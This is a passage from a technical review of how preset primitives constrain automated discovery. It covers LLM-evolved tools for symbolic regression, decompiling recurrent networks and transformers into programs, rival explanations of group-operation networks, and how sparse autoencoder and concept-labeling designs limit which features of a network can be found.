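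### A system that writes its own tools

Li, Zhang and colleagues go further and let a language model write new tools, which are short programs that, for example, detect a repeating pattern or fit one family of equations. They describe the limit of a fixed set of tools this way: "The library bounds the reachable hypothesis space."

The system started with 25 general numerical tools. A language model, GPT-5.5, used them to work through a series of problems, and a second copy of the model examined each failure. If the tools could not do what the problem required, the second copy wrote a new one in a restricted form of Python. If the first copy had misused a suitable tool, the second copy revised the instructions. The system accepted a change only if it could still solve every problem it had solved before. It ended with 33 tools. Li, Zhang and colleagues then trained a much smaller language model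 to use them.

To separate the effect of the tools from that of the small model, they also ran every tool once in a fixed order with no language model at all. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Tools | Run by | LSR-Synth, before final selection | LSR-Synth | SRSD-Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Fixed order | 41.1% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Evolved | Fixed order | 61.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
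| Evolved | Untrained small model | 54.3% | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Evolved | Trained small model | 63.6% | 79.1% | 63.8% |

The final step picks one equation from all the candidates by weighing accuracy against length. SRSD-Feynman is a set of 240 problems based on physics equations, some with irrelevant variables added.

With no tools, the small model solved none of the LSR-Synth problems. With the evolved tools and after training, it solved only two more problems out of 129 than the fixed order did. Most of the improvement came from the new tools. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a language model's suggestions help mainly where the library has gaps.

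The LSR-Synth scores overstate how well the tools work on new problems, because the system developed its tools on that benchmark. SRSD-Feynman is a fairer test because it was not used to develop the tools, and the evolved tools still scored nearly twice as high on it as the initial ones. But its equations come from well-known physics, which was almost certainly covered in the training data of GPT-5.5, the model that wrote the tools.

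### Where the limit moves

These methods relax the limit without removing it. A user of AutoSINDy lists seven operators instead of 50 finished terms, and it is much easier to know which functions generally occur in nature than to know one particular law. The generator's vocabulary, its search and, for a language model, its training data now limit which equations the program can discover.

Expanding the range of equations a program can express is easy. The eml operator can express every function on a scientific calculator, and Python can express far more. But the program must still find the right expression among all the others, and AutoSINDy's trouble with 12-node formulas shows that allowing more expressions quickly becomes harmful when the data are noisy.

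Training data also limit the equations a language model can discover, but this limit is harder to see because nobody can inspect the model's vocabulary as they can a list of operators. Xie and colleagues tested equation-writing language models on seven harder formulas. The models were almost perfectly accurate on standard forms, such as one of the oscillators, but failed badly on unusual formulas for bacterial growth and the stretching of a material. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures to the models forcing the data into familiar templates.

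The tool-writing system adds a tool to its library only after the existing tools fail, as measured by prediction error. If those tools can approximate a missing function closely enough over the available data, the system treats the problem as solved and does not search for the function.

The benchmarks do not test what happens when a law needs operators or functions that the generator lacks. AutoSINDy's operators are sufficient to express all six of its test systems, and LieDiscover's rules permit the exponentials and sines that its hardest examples need. Yao and colleagues propose withholding some operators from the programs under test, which would test this case. For a language model, the designers would have to invent a function, because the model's training data will include every standard one.

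## Translating neural networks into a fixed set of program steps

A trained neural network is a formula that a person cannot read, because its content lies in thousands or billions of numerical weights. Automated interpretability software looks for a readable account of what such a network computes. Some tools list the features that a network detects. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are small networks that rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Other tools write the network's computation as a program, and someone must choose beforehand which steps that program may contain.

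The parts of this task correspond closely to those of equation discovery:

| | Discovering an equation | Translating a network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements of a system | The network's outputs and internal values |
| Primitives | Operators or candidate terms | Program steps |
| Fit | Small error on the measurements | The same outputs as the network |
| Missing primitive | A pendulum law without a sine | A computation that no allowed step reproduces |

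The program should reproduce the network's own behavior, including its mistakes. Researchers have much better data for this than a physicist does. They can run the network on any input, read every internal value without noise, and change a value to see what happens. They need this access because two programs can give the same outputs by different steps. Adding the numbers from 1 to n one at a time gives the same total as n(n + 1)/2, so researchers cannot tell from the totals alone which method a network uses.

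### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole translation for small recurrent networks. Such a network reads a list one element at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that serves as its memory:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the hidden state, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small networks. The system, called MIPS, works in four stages.

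1. **Train.** It searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. **Simplify.** It changes the coordinates of the hidden state in ways that leave the outputs the same but turn many weights into zeros or other whole numbers.
3. **Find the states.** The hidden states often form tight clusters. MIPS labels each cluster with a few bits or integers, so that f and g become lookup tables. The network is now a finite state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states.
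4. **Find formulas.** Symbolic regression looks for the shortest formula that reproduces each table.

A formula always exists for a table of bits, because AND, OR and NOT can express any such table. For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula and then searches through combinations of ten operators.

MIPS recovered the addition method taught in schools from a network trained to add binary numbers. The network's hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labeled with two bits. One bit is the output digit, and the other is the carry, which becomes 1 when the two current digits and the previous carry add up to more than 1.

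MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures happened during translation. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

Three of the failures were on tasks where the network had to output the most frequent number so far. The networks stored the necessary information in continuous variables, but MIPS could label hidden states only with bits and integers. When the numbers are only 0 and 1, a simple integer program can do the task by adding 1 for every 1, subtracting 1 for every 0, and checking the sign of the total, but the networks had solved it another way. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding continuous variables to the forms MIPS allows.

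Other failures had a different cause. One task asked for the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. MIPS could express absolute values, since it solved two other tasks that need them. But noise and nonlinearity in the network put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no short formula fit it.

### A programming language for transformers

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer, which reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols). Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and small networks called MLPs then process each position separately. RASP is a family of programming languages whose steps resemble these operations. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a decompiler that turns a trained transformer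 into a program in D-RASP, a new dialect of RASP.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token or position. The program builds everything else from four kinds of step:

- **Select** gives a score to each pair of positions i and s, where s is no later than i. The score is q(i)ᵀAk(s), where q and k are existing variables and A is a matrix.
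- **Aggregate** turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. It then takes the weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- **Elementwise** steps apply a function to the variables at each position separately.
- **Project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to score the possible next tokens.

The program for finding the most frequent symbol in a string has three lines. It averages the token variable over all positions, uses the averages as scores and predicts the symbol with the highest score. If we ignore markers such as the one for the start of the string, the averages for abbcb are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c.

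D-RASP fixes the kinds of step a program can use, but the decompiler can fill in the matrices and functions inside them with values from the network's own weights or with entries from a library that Huang and colleagues wrote. The kinds of step and the library entries are therefore two levels of primitives. A gap in the library does less harm than a missing kind of step, because the decompiler can use the network's weights instead.

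### An exact translation with 16 million lines

Huang and colleagues proved that every transformer of the GPT-2 type has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, on one condition. The condition concerns layer normalization, an operation that transformers apply repeatedly to keep their internal values in a stable range. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The theorem requires that a constant can replace this changing divisor:

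(x − mean)/(standard deviation) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

In this formula, γ and β are learned weights, and γ′ is a new constant that absorbs the divisor.

Linear normalization matters because a transformer adds each component's output to a running total. If the normalization is linear, the effect of the total is the sum of the effects of its parts. The translation can then trace each part through the network separately and give each path its own variable. If the normalization divided by a number that depends on the whole total, the effect of each part would depend on the others.

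The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the version that also splits each elementwise step by input, the number of variables for a transformer with four heads per layer grows tenfold at every layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. The number of select steps grows even faster because they compare pairs of variables. One layer translates to a program of 56 lines, and four layers translate to 16,201,616 lines. The translation is exact but far too long to read, like the eml trees that can express every function on a calculator.

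### Pruning and the library

The decompiler prunes the program by putting an adjustable gate on each connection and training the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the program's outputs similar to the network's. A closed connection supplies a constant instead of a changing value. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the decompiler first prunes connections between whole components, then paths, and finally individual select steps. It also fits the constant that replaces the divisor in each layer normalization.

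Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of test inputs. The two agree on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position on which the network was trained. For the most frequent symbol, the 56-line and the 16-million-line translations both shrank to equivalent three-line programs.

The decompiler then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a library. The library's matrices include patterns for "the same token", "one position earlier", "every second position" and "all positions equally". Its functions include one that leaves its input unchanged and one that keeps only the largest entry. The decompiler accepts a library matrix if agreement stays at 95% or more of its level after pruning. For functions, the required agreement is about 90%.

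For one copying task, the library supplied every operation. The network must repeat a list of distinct tokens, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. The program first labels each position with the token before it. After writing 23, it finds the position labeled 23, which holds 6, and writes 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models.

Most operations in the successful programs did not match the library, whose entries replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. When no library matrix fits, the decompiler pushes the entries of the network's own matrix toward zero and then toward whole numbers. A person then reads the result as a grid whose rows and columns usually stand for tokens or positions. When no library function fits, the decompiler shows sample inputs and their effect on the predicted tokens or on attention.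 It also warns if a later attention step makes these samples unreliable by mixing several positions.

The program for sorting numbers needed this kind of reading. Its select step favors the smallest number above the current one, and its elementwise step keeps the largest entry. The library has a function that keeps the largest entry, but the decompiler did not match the step to it. A likely reason is that the network's function also signals the end of the list when no entry stands out.

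SINDy would fill such a gap with other terms from its library and return an equation that looks complete, whereas the decompiler leaves the unexplained part visible for the person reading its output to describe.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They wanted to know whether networks that still work on longer inputs, which is called length generalization, contain simple programs. For each task, they tried many network sizes and training settings and kept the network that generalized best. These are the results for the eleven algorithmic tasks:

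| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | Yes |
| Most frequent bit | 100% | Yes |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 97.9% | Yes |
| Sorting | 100% | Yes |
| Counting from one number to another | 99.3% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying in reverse, no repeated tokens | 99.6% | Yes |
| Copying, no repeated pairs of tokens | 99.7% | Yes |
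| Copying with repeats | 0% | No |
| Whether the number of 1s is even | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 0% | No |

They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In these tasks, the network must predict which symbols may come next.

| Result | Rules |
|---|---|
| Generalized and decompiled (9) | Only 1s; 10 repeated; 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s; an even number of a's; runs of a, b, c, d and e in order; one d, with only a's and b's before it and only b's and c's after it; brackets nested at most 2, 4 or 12 deep |
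| Generalized but not decompiled (5) | No three 0s in a row; a's in multiples of four; abab repeated; brackets nested at most 3 deep; strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |
| Neither (3) | Even length with an even number of 1s; number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3; no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s |

In total, the decompiler succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where the best network generalized and on none of the other six.

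High accuracy on the longest inputs and successful decompilation matched less closely when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had worked. None of the ten networks for the interleaved strings reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, yet two were decompiled. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten reached 90%, but only seven were decompiled.

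### What a failed translation means

Huang and colleagues did not expect networks that fail on longer inputs to contain short programs, so they treat the failed decompilations as a finding about those networks rather than a fault in the method. But a decompiler would also fail if a network followed a simple procedure that the allowed steps could not express. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that the method may miss a short D-RASP program that the network does follow, for example when the layer normalization is not close to linear. They think this is uncommon.

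The five languages in the middle row of the table suggest that misses may not be so rare. The clearest case is nested brackets, where the decompiler succeeded for depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, although the network for depth 3 was 100% accurate on the longest inputs. The program for depth 4 allows another opening bracket only when fewer than four are open. Replacing four with three would give a short program for depth 3, so D-RASP can express a simple solution. The decompiler failed because the network's layer normalization could not be made linear, and that doesn't show whether the network counts brackets in a similar way or does something more complicated.

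The language itself may explain why the last rule in the same row could not be decompiled. The rule is simple to state in English: find the most recent symbol other than 2 and check that it is a 0. But theoretical work predicts that C-RASP, which is equivalent to a restricted part of D-RASP without the position variable, cannot express it. Huang and colleagues note that the failed decompilation agrees with this prediction. The program would be very short in a language with a step for "most recent symbol other than 2". The network may also have relied on a shortcut, which the tests could have missed because they left out the cases of this rule known to be hard for transformers.

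Some of the evidence suggests that the networks are complicated. When Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalization and pruned the networks that had failed, most still needed many connections between components, so nonlinear normalization was not the only obstacle. But the number of connections is an imperfect guide to program length. On the most-frequent-symbol task, pruning ten networks left seven different sets of connections, yet all ten networks gave the same program.

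A further experiment restricted the inputs for six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on the longest inputs. When the program had to match the network only up to length 50, three could be decompiled. Simple programs described these three within the range where they worked, much as a cubic describes a pendulum's moderate swings. The programs could not explain why the networks failed on longer inputs, because they no longer matched them there. The other three networks still could not be decompiled, which is better evidence that they are complex, though only relative to D-RASP's steps.

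A more direct test would copy the knockout experiments on equation discovery. Researchers could take networks known to follow a simple program, remove a step the program needs, and compare the resulting failures with those above. They can already make such networks with Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformers.

### Two explanations of the same network

The choice of terms can also shape an explanation that appears to succeed. Two research teams trained the same kind of small network to combine two rearrangements of five items into one, but they reported different algorithms. The 120 possible rearrangements, called permutations, form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone.

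Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network through representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. In their account, the network does three things:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

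Adding hours on a clock works the same way. Each hour is a rotation by 30°, so 7 hours plus 8 hours is a rotation by 450°, which ends at the same place as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The trace for a candidate hour c is 2 cos(30° × (15 − c)), and it reaches its maximum of 2 at c = 3.

As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues found that two basic representations, called "sign" and "standard", accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network's input and output weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number needed for these two representations. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activity that matched the standard representation of ab, the loss, a measure of error, rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

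In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and proposed an algorithm based on cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the set of all permutations that take item 1 to place 5 is a coset.

Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. The neuron has a different code for each place: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. It takes the code for the place where the first permutation puts item 1 and subtracts the code for the place from which the second permutation moves an item to place 5. The result is zero exactly when the two places are the same. There are 25 such tests, one for each item and place, and together they identify the combined permutation.

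These two accounts predict the same scores on every input, so the output scores cannot distinguish them, just as a regression cannot distinguish two perfectly collinear terms. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of items a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is therefore the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The same count, before subtracting 1, is how many of the 25 tests both ab and c pass. If c is correct, they agree on all five items and the trace is 4. If c differs from ab by one swap, they agree on three and the trace is 2.

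Stander and colleagues looked for differences inside the network instead. They compared each neuron's activity with all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five items and chose the subgroup whose cosets best fitted the activity. Most neurons took nearly constant values on the cosets of one subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict. The average correlation between output weights was 81.4% for neurons that responded to the same coset and −0.2% for neurons that shared only the same type of subgroup. Stander and colleagues could not find the stored matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, except for the sign representation.

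They also changed the network to test their account. The neurons use a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a single neuron gives the same output for a negative sum as for zero. If the network depends on detecting zeros, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. After the change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

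### A shared account and a stricter test

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that connects the two accounts. Each matrix of the standard representation only rearranges a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. With four items instead of five, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. The neurons correspond to pairs of these vectors, so the network can use the geometry of the matrices without storing or multiplying them in full.

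Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test than agreement on outputs. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a high guarantee with less computation. The program based on their explanation ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete, or the method of calculating the guarantee may be too cautious. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

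Later work has extended both vocabularies. The exact coset account cannot explain addition modulo a prime such as 113, because that group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only zero. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces approximate cosets to cover such cases. Its initial hypothesis was that networks use the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. The networks often learned only one pattern that matched exact cosets, alongside others that did not, so the paper proposes an approximate version of the theorem as the common algorithm. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) returns to representation theory to analyze how training produces these patterns.

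*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids choosing a set of program steps by testing only whether two networks use the same algorithm. The method changes parts of one network that don't affect its behavior on the task, producing variants that should share its algorithm. It then checks whether the second network's internal values are as similar to the first network's as the variants' are.

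They tested this on transformers they had built to follow six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four algorithms based on sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two based on counting. The comparison still assumes a form in advance, because it counts two sets of internal values as similar only if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. It also doesn't describe the algorithm two networks share.

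## Finding features of a preset form in neural networks

Researchers can ask what a network's internal values represent instead of translating the whole network into program steps. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns features from the network's activations, so nobody has to list them in advance. But a person still chooses the autoencoder's design, which limits the form a feature can take.

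### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a network processes a word or an image, each layer produces a vector x, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector in three steps:

1. **Score.** The encoder calculates a score for every feature, sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ. Training sets the vector wᵢ and the number bᵢ.
2. **Select.** An activation function sets most of the scores to zero. The values that remain are the activations aᵢ.
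3. **Rebuild.** The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get x̂, an approximate copy of x.

In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The directions dᵢ make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x. Like a SINDy model, the copy is a weighted sum, but training chooses the directions, and each input gets its own weights.

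*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of encoder limits which concepts an autoencoder can isolate. The encoder determines the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. For a feature to match a concept exactly, its region must include every vector for that concept and exclude all others.

The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps only positive scores, so each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose x is a single number, and three concepts produce values near 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU feature is active either above or below some point, so it can pick out the concept at 1 or the one at 3, but not the one at 2. JumpReLU, which sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, has the same limit.

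TopK keeps only the k highest scores. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' scores, which allows more flexible regions of inputs that activate it. But if every bᵢ is zero, doubling x doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged, so the values 1, 2 and 3 would activate the same features. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in direction. It also allows the same number of active features for every input, although some concepts have more dimensions than others. For example, a language model may represent truth along a single line, but arranges the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

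Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, SpaDE, to avoid both limits. Each feature has a prototype pᵢ, a point in the same space as x, and its score is −β‖x − pᵢ‖², where β is a scaling factor. The encoder subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the activations add up to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and β = 2, the middle feature is active only between 1.25 and 2.75. The number of active features can also vary between inputs. SpaDE has a preset form too, since it works best when different concepts lie far apart.

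### Experiments with known concepts

To test these limits, Hindupur and colleagues made two-dimensional data with several clusters, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate only some of the clusters from the rest. They used the F1 score to measure how well single features matched a cluster. The score equals 1 only if a feature is active on the whole cluster and nowhere else.

| Encoder | Region of one feature | F1, separable cluster | F1, inseparable cluster |
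|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | 1.0 | At most 0.5 |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | 1.0 | At most 0.5 |
| TopK | Wedges that widen away from the origin | Fairly low | Fairly low |
| SpaDE | Flexible patches around prototypes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A feature that covers a cluster and two others of the same size has an F1 of exactly 0.5. The ReLU and JumpReLU features covered other clusters in this way. SpaDE had a milder fault, as it tended to split one of the clusters in two.

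A second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small k suited all five. The other three encoders used more features for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues then studied real networks. They trained two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and treated the parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best features matched these concepts perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. For the image network DINOv2, they used ten classes of photographs. SpaDE had the best-matching features in every class and reached an F1 of 1 for four of them: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. It also found features for parts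 of objects, such as fins, snouts and church windows.

The synthetic results are the clearest, but Hindupur and colleagues built those datasets to have the properties SpaDE handles. With real networks, they had to assume that parts of speech and photograph classes are the concepts the network uses. They also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

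Several features together can sometimes isolate a concept that no single feature can. In the example with values near 1, 2 and 3, one ReLU feature could be active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, and only the middle concept would activate both. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, put simply, a group of ReLU features can isolate a concept only if no other data lie inside its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes containing the concept's data. A cluster surrounded by others meets this condition, but a ring with another cluster inside it does not.

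In experiments, the best single ReLU feature for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. For photographs of tench, using five features raised the F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. Combining features this way is like writing √x as exp(½ × ln x). The dictionary can express the concept, but only at greater length, so a researcher who inspects one feature at a time will miss it.

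### Curved and time-dependent features

Some concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days, years, colors and temperatures lie along smooth curves or curved surfaces. These shapes affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly.

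An autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length, or with features that each cover a short stretch, such as separate detectors for Monday and Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's activations and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variation. On average, the autoencoders used far more features than a curve has dimensions, and many features overlapped. On the curve for calendar years, most autoencoders had features for the final digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. The autoencoders fit the activations well, but no single feature revealed the curve, just as no single term of a power series in θ reveals a sine.

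Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes afterwards by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This produced groups for temperature, color and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the boundaries between groups.

Standard autoencoders also treat every token separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) showed that the training objective implicitly assumes that features at different positions are independent and that the number of active features follows the same pattern throughout a text. Neither assumption fits language well. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in a token's activation, and activations took up more dimensions as a text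 went on.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. On web text, its reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as that of the best standard autoencoder, but the two methods described the network very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing component of the activations, while the standard features scored between 0.35 and 0.37. It also grouped words correctly in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method also makes an assumption, that the new parts are independent.

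*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides further evidence that standard designs leave out information about time. Features from earlier tokens improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but features from shuffled documents did not.

A single number per feature also cannot show where in an image the feature appears. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) instead gives each feature a map of activations. As a handwritten digit moved across a series of images, a standard autoencoder kept switching features, while the new design kept nearly the same features and shifted their maps.

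Even two runs of the same design can produce different dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the overlap was sometimes as low as 30%. Using TopK, they achieved an average similarity of 0.80 between dictionaries trained on a language model's activations. Agreement between runs makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of the random starting weights, but it cannot show that the preset form is right, because every run used the same encoder.

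The encoder can affect the angles between features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) studied autoencoders whose encoder must use the same unit-length directions as the decoder, without the added numbers bᵢ. Training pushes features that are active together in such an autoencoder toward right angles, and a researcher could mistake these angles for a property of the network being studied.

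### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

The features of an autoencoder have no names. An older approach starts with the names and looks for neurons that match them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colors. Their program labels each neuron of an image network as follows:

1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
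2. Mark the parts of every image where the neuron exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the neuron and the concept share by the total area that they cover.
4. Choose the concept with the highest score, provided it is above 0.04.

The threshold is so low that two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method because even the best published examples scored no more than 0.30. A match also does not show that the network uses the neuron for that concept.

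However, when Bau and colleagues replaced one layer's neurons with random mixtures of them that preserved all the information, the number of matched concepts fell by 80%, so the matches are not arbitrary.

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron will score poorly if its concept is not on the list. Among neurons that people could interpret, human raters in their test accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last layer tested, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the list had too few colors and textures to describe what those neurons detect. *CoSy* (2024) points out another restriction, that each neuron can receive only one concept.

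A concept missing from the candidate list can also lead to a wrong label that looks convincing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the same overlap score is calculated by counting images instead of areas, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. Without "pet" on the list, the program would return "dog" with a respectable-looking score.

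Other scores can fail to single out the right concept even when it is available. For a neuron that responds to pets, a score that measures only how many of the activating images contain the concept rates "animal" as highly as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by deleting half of a concept's labels or adding extra ones. Only five reliably gave a worse result in both cases, as a sound measure should.

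### How the choice of images changes the explanation

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network twice, using two different sets of labeled images. The network classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two sets. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using the first set and "horse" using the second.

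They also tested a method that represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations. For 32 concepts that appeared in both image sets, the directions from the two sets had an average similarity of 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The concepts are not equally common in the two sets, which may explain part of the difference. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one set and 0.5% in the other.

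Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the networks had learned the listed concepts. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognizes those objects first. But when the researchers trained simple classifiers on a network's activations, the concepts were usually harder to detect than the scenes they were supposed to explain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 7.6 for concepts and 37.5 for scenes. Some concepts have as few as ten labeled images, which may account for part of the gap.

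A longer list of concepts would fill some gaps in the vocabulary but make explanations harder to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognized 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had to check 8, but only 57% when they had to check 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

The statistical cost of a longer list is small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far the chosen concept can fall short of the best one on the list. If the score is the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

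2√(ln(2m/δ)/(2n))

where m is the number of concepts and n is the number of randomly drawn images. With 1,197 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is 0.046. A list ten times as long would raise it only to 0.051. Extra candidates do far less harm here than in sparse regression, because the program compares concepts one at a time instead of fitting them all together. The guarantee covers only the concepts on the list, so it would apply equally to "dog" in the example without "pet".

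### Labels in free text

Researchers can avoid the fixed list by collecting passages that strongly activate a feature and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. They score the description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict which words or passages activate the feature. The model can write any description, so the vocabulary appears to be open.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that a feature reflects something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and used the descriptions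 to judge whether marked words activated them.

In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A likely reason is that even a random network responds consistently to the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description such as "the word *river*" will be accurate. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

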